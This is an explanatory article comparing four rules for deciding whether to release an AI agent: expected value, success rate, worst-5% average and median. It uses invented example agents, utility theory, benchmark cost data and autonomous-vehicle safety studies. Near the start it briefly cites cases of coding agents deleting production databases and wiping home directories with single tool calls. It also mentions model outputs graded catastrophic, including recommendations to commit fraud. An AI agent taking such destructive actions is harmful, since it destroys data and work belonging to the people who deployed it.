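# Four rules for deciding whether to release an AI agent: expected value, success rate, bounded downside and median outcome

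## The release decision and four ways to judge it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can search records, edit files, run code, send messages or issue refunds with little supervision. Before an agent starts on a job, someone has to choose between releasing it and leaving things as they are. That person normally has some test results and an existing way of doing the work.

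A developer could decide to release an AI agent if it gains more than it loses on average (expected value), if it succeeds often enough (success rate), if its worst losses stay within a limit (bounded downside), or if its typical result is good (median outcome). All four rules sound reasonable, and they give the same answer for many agents but not for all, even when everyone accepts the same test results.

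The difference is largest for an agent that is usually right but occasionally causes ruinous losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, cites cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases and wiped home directories with single tool calls. It examines when an autonomous agent is worth deploying if nobody has priced such losses in advance.

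### Net value and the baseline

The net value of one use of the agent, *X*, is the gain or loss compared with a baseline. The baseline is what would have happened without the agent, usually the present process, and its value is zero by definition. *X* is unknown before the task runs, so each agent has a probability distribution over possible values of *X*. Not releasing also has a distribution, with all its probability at zero. The release decision is a choice between these distributions, and each of the four rules summarizes a distribution as one number.

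*X* must include all the agent's costs. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) start with the value that correct completions deliver per request and subtract the cost of running the model, retries and human review. For each kind of failure that has a price, they also subtract its probability times the damage it does. A failure counts both as value not delivered and as damage done, but no single loss counts twice.

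Abbas and colleagues also explain why they subtract cost from value instead of dividing value by cost. Suppose a correct completion is worth $1, and one system completes 20% of requests at a cost of $0.01 per request while another completes 90% at $0.10. The first system has the higher ratio of value to cost, 20 compared with 9, because its cost is so low, even though it completes few requests. Subtracting cost from value gives $0.19 per request for the first system and $0.80 for the second, which ranks them in the order an operator would want.

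A release decision covers the agent together with the checks around it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for qualifying agents for business use, evaluates an agent jointly with an oversight policy, meaning a rule for when a person steps in. On this view, the same model under two different review rules counts as two candidates, each with its own distribution of outcomes.

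For the rest of this section, we assume that each decision covers a single task and that the probabilities are known exactly. In practice, repeating a task many times can change what the rules recommend, and a deployer has to estimate the probabilities from tests.

### The four rules in words and symbols

A deployer can use each rule as a pass mark, to decide whether to release an agent at all, or as a ranking, to pick the best of several candidates. The top-ranked agent may still be bad, because a ranking only compares the candidates with each other.

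Expected value is the average net value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: E(*X*) = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … . An agent passes if E(*X*) > 0, and agents with higher E(*X*) rank higher. For an agent that gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, the expected value is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive exactly when *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), the break-even success rate.

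Decision theorists usually apply the same formula to utility, the subjective worth of an outcome, but the expected-value rule used here applies it to money and counts every dollar equally. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses three bets to show what an average leaves out. The first wins 10 or loses 1 on a fair coin toss. The second wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001 on the same toss. The third is a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million, and it otherwise loses 1. All three have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

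The success rate is the probability that a run succeeds, which requires a definition of success. Chatrath and colleagues use a yes-or-no test, fixed in advance for each workflow, which may require the right procedure as well as the right answer. In the example below, success means beating the baseline, so the success rate is P(*X* > 0). An agent passes if its success rate meets a minimum, such as 90%, and agents with higher rates rank higher. As Chatrath and colleagues observe, the measure counts all failed runs equally, however severe the failure.

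The bounded-downside rule uses the worst-5% average, which is the mean of the lowest 5% of outcomes. If *q*(*u*) is the quantile at *u*, the value below which a share *u* of outcomes falls, then the worst-5% average is (1/0.05) × ∫ *q*(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to 0.05. An agent passes if this average is no worse than a set limit, for instance −$50, and agents with higher averages rank higher. The average is −1,000,001 for the coin toss over a million and −1 for the small coin toss, so this rule distinguishes two bets that have the same expected value. The 5% is a convention, and a deployer could use the worst 1% instead.

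In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002) showed to be the same quantity in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. It is easy to confuse with value at risk, the loss that the outcome exceeds with no more than a stated probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk is the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, while expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases. Two portfolios can therefore have the same value at risk and very different losses beyond it.

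The median outcome is a net value *m* such that at least half of outcomes are *m* or higher and at least half are *m* or lower (P(*X* ≥ *m*) ≥ ½ and P(*X* ≤ *m*) ≥ ½). An agent passes if *m* > 0, and the ranking puts the highest median first. An agent whose outcomes split exactly evenly can have many medians (every number from −1 to 10 for the small coin toss), so the rule needs a convention such as taking the midpoint. Apart from such ties, a median above zero means that the agent beats the baseline more than half the time. The pass mark is therefore equivalent to a success-rate rule with the minimum set at one half, but the ranking differs from a success-rate ranking because it depends on how much the middle run gains.

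### Four agents, four winners

Suppose four agents are candidates for the same job, with the following invented figures in dollars per task.

| Agent | Outcomes | Expected value | Success rate | Median | Worst-5% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1,000 with probability 0.30; −100 with 0.70 | 0.30 × 1,000 − 0.70 × 100 = 300 − 70 = +230 | 30% | −100 | −100 |
| B | +20 with probability 0.98; −2,000 with 0.02 | 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 19.60 − 40 = −20.40 | 98% | +20 | (0.02 × −2,000 + 0.03 × 20) ÷ 0.05 = −788 |
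| C | +60 with probability 0.55; −40 with 0.45 | 0.55 × 60 − 0.45 × 40 = 33 − 18 = +15 | 55% | +60 | −40 |
| D | +10 with probability 0.85; −5 with 0.15 | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 5 = 8.50 − 0.75 = +7.75 | 85% | +10 | −5 |

A ranks first by expected value, B by success rate, C by median and D by worst-5% average. The expected-value order (A, C, D, B) is the reverse of the success-rate order (B, D, C, A). This is partly because of how the example is built, but the mechanism is general. A usually fails, but its losses are small and its gains are large, while B has the opposite profile. A breaks even at a success rate of 100/1,100, or about 9%, and it succeeds 30% of the time. B needs a success rate of 2,000/2,020, or about 99%, but it succeeds 98% of the time.

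In a typical hundred tasks, B loses $2,000 twice and gains $20 the other 98 times. The worst five tasks are the two losses and three of the gains, which total −$3,940, so B's worst-5% average is −$788. Averaging every result at or below the 5% quantile gives the wrong answer here. B's 5% quantile is +$20, which is also its best result, so this method includes every run and returns the plain average, −$20.40. The 2001 definition by Acerbi and Tasche corrects for this by removing the surplus, so that exactly 5% of the probability enters the average. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* notes in its abstract that distributions with lumps like these are common when people work from scenarios or finite samples, and an agent test is a finite sample. Plain value at risk is no better than the quantile method here, since at the 5% level it shows no loss for B, which loses money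 on only 2% of tasks.

If B's rare loss doubled to $4,000, its expected value would fall to −$60.40 and its worst-5% average to −$1,588, but its success rate and median would not change. Doubling A's gain to $2,000 would change only its expected value.

Now set a pass mark for each rule.

| Pass mark | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value above 0 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Success rate of at least 90% | fail | pass | fail | fail |
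| Worst-5% average loss of at most $50 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Median above 0 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

No agent passes all four rules. C and D each fail only on success rate, and D misses that threshold by five points, so it would have passed all four if the deployer had required 80%. Zero is a natural threshold because it is the baseline, but someone has to choose the 90% and the $50. *agent-risk* (2026) warns that a deployer could pick a loss or a margin that favours approval, and proposes declaring the decision rule before reading the results. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to release B could look at the table and then choose success rate as the rule.

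Changing the baseline can also change which agents pass and how they rank. Suppose the present process is worth $25 more per task than the deployer believed, so every outcome in the table drops by $25. Expected values become +$205 for A, −$45.40 for B, −$10 for C and −$17.25 for D. Their order is unchanged, but only A now passes. Success rates change more abruptly because B's ordinary result becomes a loss of $5 and D's a loss of $15. Both agents fall to 0%, and C ranks first on success rate with 55%. The shift lowers every agent's expected value, median and worst-5% average by the same amount, so rankings by those measures stay the same, but a ranking by success rate can change.

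Published frameworks tend to combine the rules, using one to filter candidates and another to rank those that pass. Chatrath and colleagues keep only the candidates that meet a target success rate and, if the deployer wants one, a limit on severe losses, then choose the cheapest to operate. With a 90% target and the $50 limit, none of the four agents would pass, and the framework would report that no candidate supports the request. Abbas and colleagues instead exclude any system that exceeds hard caps on the probability of critical failures, then choose the one with the highest expected net value. If a deployer capped the chance of a $2,000 loss at 1%, B would be excluded and A would be chosen, even though A loses money on 70% of its tasks.

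### When the rules cannot disagree

In some comparisons the choice of rule makes no difference. An agent with net value *X* has first-order stochastic dominance over one with net value *Y* if it is at least as likely to reach every level of net value, and more likely to reach some level: P(*X* ≥ *x*) ≥ P(*Y* ≥ *x*) for every *x*, with a strict inequality somewhere. None of the four rules then ranks the dominant agent lower.

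If *X* dominates *Y*, then every quantile of *X* is at least as high as the same quantile of *Y*. The expected value is the average of all the quantiles, and the worst-5% average is the average of the lowest 5% of them. Acerbi and Tasche proved in their 2002 paper that the latter holds for lumpy distributions as well as smooth ones. The median is the quantile at 50%, and the success rate is the share of quantiles above zero. Raising the quantiles cannot lower any of these four numbers, so *X* scores at least as high as *Y* on all of them.

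A revised version of C that gains $60 with probability 0.60 and otherwise loses $30 dominates the original. Its expected value is $24 instead of $15, its success rate is 60% instead of 55%, and its worst-5% average is −$30 instead of −$40, while the median stays at $60. It also passes any mark that the original passes. Dominance compares distributions, so the original may still do better on particular tasks. A dominant agent could also have the lower success rate if a run that makes money can still count as a failure, for example because it skipped a required step.

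Each of A to D ranks first outright under at least one rule. A dominated agent never does, so none of the four dominates another, and we don't need to compare their distributions to know this. Dominance is also little help in deciding whether to release an agent. An agent dominates the baseline only if it never loses, and the baseline dominates the agent only if the agent never gains, but nearly every agent worth arguing about sometimes gains and sometimes loses. Dominance is more useful for choosing between versions of an agent, because an update may cut the failure rate and change nothing else.

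Second-order stochastic dominance, a weaker relation, constrains only two of the four rules. It holds when, for every share of outcomes from the worst upwards, one option's average over that share is at least as high as the other's. A share of 5% gives the worst-5% average and a share of 100% gives the expected value, so the rules based on these two measures never rank such a pair in opposite orders. The baseline dominates B in this sense, because the average over any share of B's worst outcomes is negative and the baseline's is always zero. B therefore fails on expected value and bounded downside, although it passes on success rate and median outcome.

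The expected value, or mean, and the median differ by at most one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their mean. Hotelling and Solomons published this result in 1932, and Maruyama (2023) gives a short proof in *A sharper bound of the Hotelling-Solomons inequality*. The gap between mean and median is no larger than the average distance of outcomes from the median. That distance is no larger than the average distance from the mean, because the median is the point that makes average distance smallest, and the average distance from the mean never exceeds the standard deviation. For a finite set of results, Maruyama's bound is tighter, at about 0.82 standard deviations for ten runs and 0.98 for a hundred.

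So if either an agent's expected value or its median is more than one standard deviation above zero, the other must be positive too. D's expected value of $7.75 exceeds its standard deviation of about $5.36, so its median must be positive. C's median of $60 exceeds its standard deviation of about $49.75, so its expected value must be positive. For A and B, the standard deviations are roughly $504 and $283, far larger than either agent's mean or median, so the mean and median can fall on opposite sides of zero, and for both agents they do.

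## The case for expected value

When the mean and the median lead to different decisions, as they do for A and B, a deployer has to choose between them. The main argument for the mean is that a firm that runs an agent many times ends up with the sum of its gains and losses. Expected value is the only one of the four measures that the firm can multiply by the number of tasks to get its expected total.

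### Totals over many tasks

Expected value counts every outcome in proportion to its probability and size. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, halving an outcome's probability and doubling its size leaves its contribution unchanged. Each of the other rules leaves out part of the distribution, so doubling A's gain would change only its expected value.

Over a thousand tasks, A's expected total is +$230,000, C's is +$15,000, D's is +$7,750 and B's is −$20,400. These totals hold even if the tasks influence one another, because expected values add. If the tasks are independent, the actual total is also likely to be relatively close to the expected one, because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of tasks while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A's standard deviation over a thousand tasks is about $15,900, so a total near zero is practically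 impossible. B should fail about twenty times, and the chance that it fails nine times or fewer, as it must to finish ahead, is below 1%.

A deployer who preferred D to A because D's losses are smaller would therefore give up about $222,000 over the thousand tasks. A's winning runs gain several times as much as its losing runs lose. The argument for expected value is weaker if there are only a few tasks, if one failure can bankrupt the firm or if many runs fail together. It also assumes that gains and losses add up, and stakes that compound need a different calculation.

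### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Long-run totals offer little reassurance to someone who will run the agent only once. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a second defence of expected value, which starts from axioms of rational choice and also applies to single decisions. Its main result is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

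The theorem concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It assumes that the person can compare any two lotteries and that the preferences are transitive, so that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. It also assumes continuity, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The last assumption, independence, is that mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes the preference between them. Under these assumptions, there is a utility function *u* such that the person prefers X to Y exactly when E[*u*(X)] is greater than E[*u*(Y)]. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary.

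The theorem does not prove that anyone should maximize expected money. A person who gains less utility from each additional dollar will turn down some bets with a positive expected monetary value and still satisfy every axiom. Economists call this risk aversion.

One common curve is *u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/*r*), where *r* is the deployer's risk tolerance in dollars. A smaller *r* bends the curve more. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that the deployer would value as much as one run of the agent. For this curve, it equals −*r* × ln E[e^(−*X*/*r*)]. The certainty equivalents for the four agents are as follows.

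| Agent | Expected value | Certainty equivalent, *r* = $1,000 | Certainty equivalent, *r* = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$230 | +$123 | −$64 |
| B | −$20.40 | −$103 | −$1,609 |
| C | +$15 | +$13.76 | +$2.72 |
| D | +$7.75 | +$7.74 | +$7.60 |

With a risk tolerance of $1,000, the ranking is still A, C, D, B. At $100 it becomes D, C, A, B, the same order the worst-5% average gives. A defender of expected utility can therefore be quite cautious without adopting a separate rule for bad outcomes.

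The utility curve has to suit the deployer, though. At a risk tolerance of $100, A remains unacceptable even if its gain rises from $1,000 to $1 million, because no gain can make up for a 70% chance of losing $100. That would be an odd preference for a company to which $100 is trivial. When losses are small relative to the deployer's resources, a sensible curve is almost straight, so maximizing expected utility is nearly the same as maximizing expected money.

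Many people violate the axioms. In a case from 1953 that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, the economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. Both choices depend on whether an 11% chance of $1 million is better than a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing, so no utility function fits both answers. Defenders of the theorem treat the pattern as a mistake. Critics reply that certainty has a value of its own, which the independence axiom leaves out. The experiment can't settle this because the theorem is about what people should choose, not what they do choose.

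### The break-even success rate

Releasing an agent with success rate *p* has positive expected value when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, where *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. This rearranges to *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, so the break-even success rate is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

| Agent | Gain | Loss | Break-even success rate | Actual success rate | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
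| A | $1,000 | $100 | 9.1% | 30% | +20.9 |
| B | $20 | $2,000 | 99.0% | 98% | −1.0 |
| C | $60 | $40 | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| D | $10 | $5 | 33.3% | 85% | +51.7 |

One failure by B cancels the gains from 100 successes, and B succeeds only 49 times for each failure. Halving its failure rate to 1% would still leave it losing 20 cents per task, because it needs a 99.01% success rate to break even. Reducing the damage from each failure may be easier. At a 98% success rate, B breaks even when a failure costs $980, so a spending limit or a reliable backup that kept losses below that figure would make B worth running without improving the model.

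Expected value equals the margin multiplied by *G* + *L*. D has by far the widest margin, but its good and bad outcomes are only $15 apart, so its expected value is 0.517 × $15, or $7.75. A's margin is less than half as wide, but its outcomes are $1,100 apart. On this view, a single target such as 90% for every agent makes little sense, because the right target depends on what success and failure are worth in each job.

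### The agency threshold

The baseline is often another AI tool. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compare an agent that carries out a task with a chat assistant that only helps the user do it. Their "agency threshold" is the success rate at which the agent becomes the better choice.

They start from the expected cost of a task, which has three parts: the time it takes (including oversight), the friction of interruptions and of switching between applications, and the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Let *K* be the agent's cost in time and friction minus the chat assistant's, and let *μ* be the mean cost of a failure. The agent is at least as cheap when

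*K* + (1 − *R*_agent)*μ* ≤ (1 − *R*_chat)*μ*,

where each *R* is a success rate. Subtracting the failure terms from both sides leaves *K* ≤ (*R*_agent − *R*_chat)*μ*, and dividing by *μ* gives the threshold:

*R*_agent ≥ *R*\* = *R*_chat + *K*/*μ*.

Under the expected-value rule, the agent's extra reliability must outweigh its extra time and friction. In a simulated comparison by Alpay and Alpay, the chat assistant succeeds on about 60% of tasks and the agent on about 80%. The agent's extra time and friction add a loss of 0.4, and a failure adds an average loss of 1, so the agent would need to succeed on about 100% of tasks to match the chat assistant's expected value. The inputs are invented, so the simulation illustrates the formula but is not evidence about real agents.

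The derivation uses the same *μ* for both tools. This favors the agent, because a person usually reads a chat assistant's bad advice before acting on it, while an agent may already have acted. Suppose *K* is 0.1 and the chat assistant succeeds 60% of the time, with a loss of 1 for each failure. The agent's success threshold is 70% if its loss per failure is also 1, and 85% if that loss is 2.

Alpay and Alpay also claim that heavy-tailed failure costs, where a few failures are extremely expensive, favour earlier use of agents. They reason that the threshold for a single task is *R*_chat + *K*/(cost of failure on that task), which falls as that cost rises. This is correct if *K* is positive. A slower but more reliable agent is worth the wait on tasks where mistakes are expensive.

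If the agent saves time or friction, *K* is negative and the effect reverses. The threshold is then below *R*_chat and rises towards it as failures become more expensive. Suppose an agent saves $2 of time per task but succeeds 90% of the time, while the chat assistant succeeds 95% of the time. The five-point gap costs more than $2 per task on average once a failure costs more than $40, so a heavier tail makes the agent suitable for fewer tasks. This case is more relevant to many firms because they often consider agents for their speed and lower cost.

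Even with a positive *K*, the claim needs a condition. Suppose the agent is worth using on tasks where a failure causes a loss of at least 2. If every failure causes a loss of 3, the agent is worth using on all tasks. If 99% of failures cause a loss of 1 and 1% cause a loss of 201, the mean loss is still 3 and the tail is much heavier, but the agent is worth using on only 1% of tasks. A deployer who has to choose one tool for every task can ignore the shape of the tail, because the overall threshold depends only on the mean loss.

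### The cost of a correct answer

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) apply expected value to language models that can retry after a failure. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, independently of earlier attempts, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts and costs *C*/*R* on average. They compare this with the cost of hiring a human expert, who they assume is almost always right.

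They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of problems, and calculated the average cost when each problem goes to the model or the expert, whichever is cheaper. For two-digit addition, the average was $0.000048 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's more expensive o1. A model that costs more per attempt can still be cheaper overall if the alternative rarely succeeds. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the average was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with o1, and o3-mini had the lowest at $2.03.

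The lowest available cost also fell between May 2024 and February 2025, halving about every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME. Taking a majority vote among three or four answers, a common way to raise accuracy, produced no saving on any of the six sets.

Ranking systems by cost per correct answer can give a different result from subtracting cost from value, which Abbas and colleagues argue for. In their example, the system they rank last completes 20% of requests and costs 5 cents per correct answer, while the one that completes 90% costs 11 cents. The rankings differ because Abbas and colleagues count a failed request as lost value, while Erol and colleagues let the model try until it succeeds. Retrying also requires someone to check each answer. If each check costs more than about 1.6 cents, the 90% system becomes cheaper per correct answer even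 with unlimited retries.

### Try, check and redo

Professional work takes much longer to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, measured this on 220 tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes ($361 at median wages) to do a task themselves and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's attempt. Other experts compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

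In the simplest procedure, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is *M* + *V* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the cost of running the model, *V* the cost of review, *H* the cost of the human work and *w* the model's win rate, or how often graders preferred its work to the professional's. For GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%, the expected cost using average figures is about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. An unaided expert costs $361, about 1.18 times as much.

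| Model | Win rate | Cost advantage without review or redoing | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than not using it. A success saves about $274, which is the cost of the human work minus the cost of the model and review, and a failure wastes about $87. The break-even win rate is therefore 87/361, or 24%. This lies between the win rates of GPT-4o and o4-mini, which is why the switch from loss to saving occurs between those two models. As the number of tries grows, the expected cost approaches (*M* + *V*)/*w*, the cost per correct answer including review.

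The win rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, but the 24% depends almost entirely on human wages and review times, so it remains a useful benchmark for newer models on similar work. It may be too strict, because Patwardhan and colleagues counted only outright wins, and a deployer who also accepted work as good as the professional's would redo fewer tasks. They acknowledge ignoring the time spent reviewing human work and the possibility that it is poor too.

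A more serious omission is the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge. When they had other experts grade GPT-5's losing attempts, roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. That is a little under 2% of all tasks. The one-try procedure saves about $54 per task, so if reviewers missed every one of these errors, an average loss of around $3,000 per error would cancel the saving. If they caught nine out of ten, the break-even loss would be around $30,000 for each error they missed. That is a low estimate for some of the work in the benchmark, such as a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

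### The cost of waiting for near-perfection

The best-known argument against demanding near-perfect machines is about autonomous vehicles. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many lives the United States would lose by keeping these vehicles off the roads until they were far safer than people. It compared allowing them when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

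RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of RAND's 500 scenarios. In one, vehicles that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, sales wait until 2040, when the vehicles are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt these vehicles faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

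In the model, the permissive policy saved more lives over about 15 years under "nearly all conditions", according to a passage of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over about 30 years, it did so under every combination the researchers explored. This is expected-value reasoning with lives in place of dollars. A vehicle that is 10% safer already has positive net value per mile, so each year of delay means more expected deaths, and vehicles that drive more miles also improve faster.

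The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users supply the rates of adoption and safety improvement, rather than the model predicting them. Users also supply the growth in travel and the safety of ordinary cars, and the model calculates the deaths. Winning in all 500 scenarios therefore shows that the conclusion is robust across the futures the researchers chose to include. They knew it might not hold if a crash provoked a public backlash and stopped the industry. For that reason, Kalra told RAND that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND also disclosed that her husband was running a driverless-vehicle company at the time.

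Events did not follow either scenario. By 2026, the main American deployment was a fleet of robotaxis in selected cities, run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, rather than cars for private buyers. According to company figures in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

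The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though it studied fewer miles, about 50 million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, but also a crash rate 4% above the human one in Austin.

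The choice of human baseline also matters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* explains that Waymo uses police data from the areas where it drives, leaves out freeways and adds an estimate of unreported injuries. Its cities have almost no snow, and the comparison cannot adjust for some factors, including the time of day. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars, so part of the gap may reflect automatic emergency braking. For a release decision, the right comparison is with the trip the passenger would otherwise have taken, perhaps in a recent car with a professional driver.

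These data support releasing Waymo's vehicles under the conditions in which they already drive. They do not test RAND's main claim, which concerned vehicles only 10% better than human drivers, because Waymo's appear to be much better than that. They also cannot confirm the number of lives saved. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and more than 37,000 people died on the roads in 2016, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. That is too few for a reliable comparison, because averages are hard to estimate when the losses that matter most are rare. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

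### One scale for every outcome

To calculate an expected value, a deployer has to express all outcomes in the same unit. RAND could count lives and leave everything else out. Cities that are reluctant to admit Waymo cite traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs, according to Infobae, and neither is easy to convert into injuries avoided. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the same article that aggregate safety dashboards can understate unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The harm done when an agent leaks medical records or insults a grieving customer is similarly hard to convert into a common unit.

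Defenders of expected value reply that every release decision puts a price on failure anyway. Someone who releases B, knowing that it gains $20 and fails 2% of the time, is treating a failure as if it cost less than $980. Calculating expected value makes that figure explicit, so other people can dispute it. The deployer often doesn't need an exact price, only a judgment about whether it is above or below $980. Most people could make that judgment at once if the failure were a leaked medical record.

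This reply works well when all reasonable prices lead to the same decision. When they don't, the calculation shows what the disagreement is about but cannot resolve it. The reply also assumes that enough money can make up for any harm. Someone who denies this for certain harms, or for harms to people who receive none of the gains, will want a limit that no amount of profit can override.

### Small chances of enormous outcomes

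Suppose that D also has a one-in-a-million chance per task of causing a $10 million loss. Its expected value then falls by $10, from +$7.75 to −$2.25, so D fails. If the chance is one in two million, D passes at +$2.75. A test of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly show no such loss in either case, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Gains cause the same problem, because a speculative one-in-a-million chance of an enormous profit could justify releasing an agent that loses money on every ordinary task.

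One response is to ignore very small probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe people who disregard the least likely outcomes at both ends of the distribution. This may be reasonable for a single bet, but for an agent it depends on what counts as one decision. If D performs a million tasks a year, its one-in-a-million loss has a 63% chance of happening at least once that year. A deployer who ignored the loss on each task would be ignoring something that will probably happen within the year.

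A curved utility function limits the influence of unlikely jackpots but not of unlikely catastrophes. The curve above never rises beyond 1, so even an unlimited gain adds little when its probability is tiny. The curve has no lower limit, and it gives a remote catastrophe more weight than plain dollars would. If an agent could cause a catastrophe, using the curve makes the decision even more sensitive to a probability that the deployer can only guess.

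## The case for a minimum success rate

To set a minimum success rate, the buyer and seller of an agent need only agree on a definition of success, a set of test tasks and a percentage. Expected value, by contrast, can depend on prices that people dispute and on probabilities that nobody has measured.

### A standard that others can check

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to audit patient records. Its doctors, lawyers and accountants can agree on what a correct audit looks like even if they never agree on what a wrong one costs. They can then sign a contract that requires 90% correct answers on 400 randomly chosen records. Anyone with the records and the answer key can repeat the count. A clause requiring positive expected value would be much harder to enforce, because after seeing the results each side could argue for whatever cost per error suited it.

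Companies also have to satisfy auditors. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that businesses expect agents to work within compliance and auditing frameworks that require repeatable behavior, so occasional success is not enough. Chatrath and colleagues propose a procedure that would suit such an auditor. The evaluator defines success in advance, chooses the agent's settings using one set of cases, and then tests the agent on another set without changing those settings. If the agent fails, the evaluator can't adjust it and try the same cases again. The record lists the versions of the model, the tools and the grading rules, so an auditor can check whether the agent in use is still the one that passed. It doesn't include targets, so organizations that accept different levels of risk can apply different thresholds to the same results.

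A success rate is also more stable than an average, but only because it ignores how severe each failure is. In a test of 400 tasks, one result can change the rate by at most 0.25 percentage points, while one unusually large loss can turn a positive average into a negative one.

### When the threshold agrees with expected value

If every success gains the same amount *G* and every failure loses the same amount *L*, a success threshold can replace expected value. Expected value then equals (*G* + *L*) × (success rate − break-even rate), so it is positive exactly when the agent's success rate is above the break-even rate. A deployer who uses the break-even rate as the threshold will therefore make the same decision under both rules. Both rules also rank agents with the same *G* and *L* in the same order, because a higher success rate always means a higher expected value.

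Choosing the threshold still requires weighing the harm of a failure against the benefit of a success, but only as a ratio. A threshold of *p* is the break-even rate when a failure does *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much harm as a success does good. That ratio is 9 for a threshold of 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. People who can't put a dollar figure on a wrong audit may still be able to judge whether it does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

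When individual gains and losses vary, the same formula holds with *G* as the average gain from a success and *L* as the average loss from a failure. The equivalence still holds if these averages are the same for every agent under consideration. They usually differ when agents succeed on different kinds of tasks.

### Tasks of unequal value

In a hypothetical batch of 100 tasks, 95 are worth $10 each and five are worth $1,000 each. A failed task earns nothing but causes no further loss. One agent completes all the $10 tasks and none of the $1,000 tasks. Another completes all five $1,000 tasks and 45 of the $10 tasks.

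| Agent | Success rate | Value earned, out of $5,950 | Value-weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 small tasks | 95% | $950 | 16% |
| 5 large and 45 small tasks | 50% | $5,450 | 92% |

A 90% threshold would admit the first agent and reject the second, which earns almost six times as much.

Value-weighted success is the value of the completed tasks divided by the value of all tasks. It equals the ordinary success rate plus a correction, which is the covariance between value and success divided by the average value of a task. The correction is −79 points for the first agent and +42 for the second. When an agent is equally likely to succeed on low-value and high-value tasks, the correction is zero and the ordinary success rate is a fair guide to the value earned. If valuable tasks tend to be harder, the ordinary rate overstates the agent's performance.

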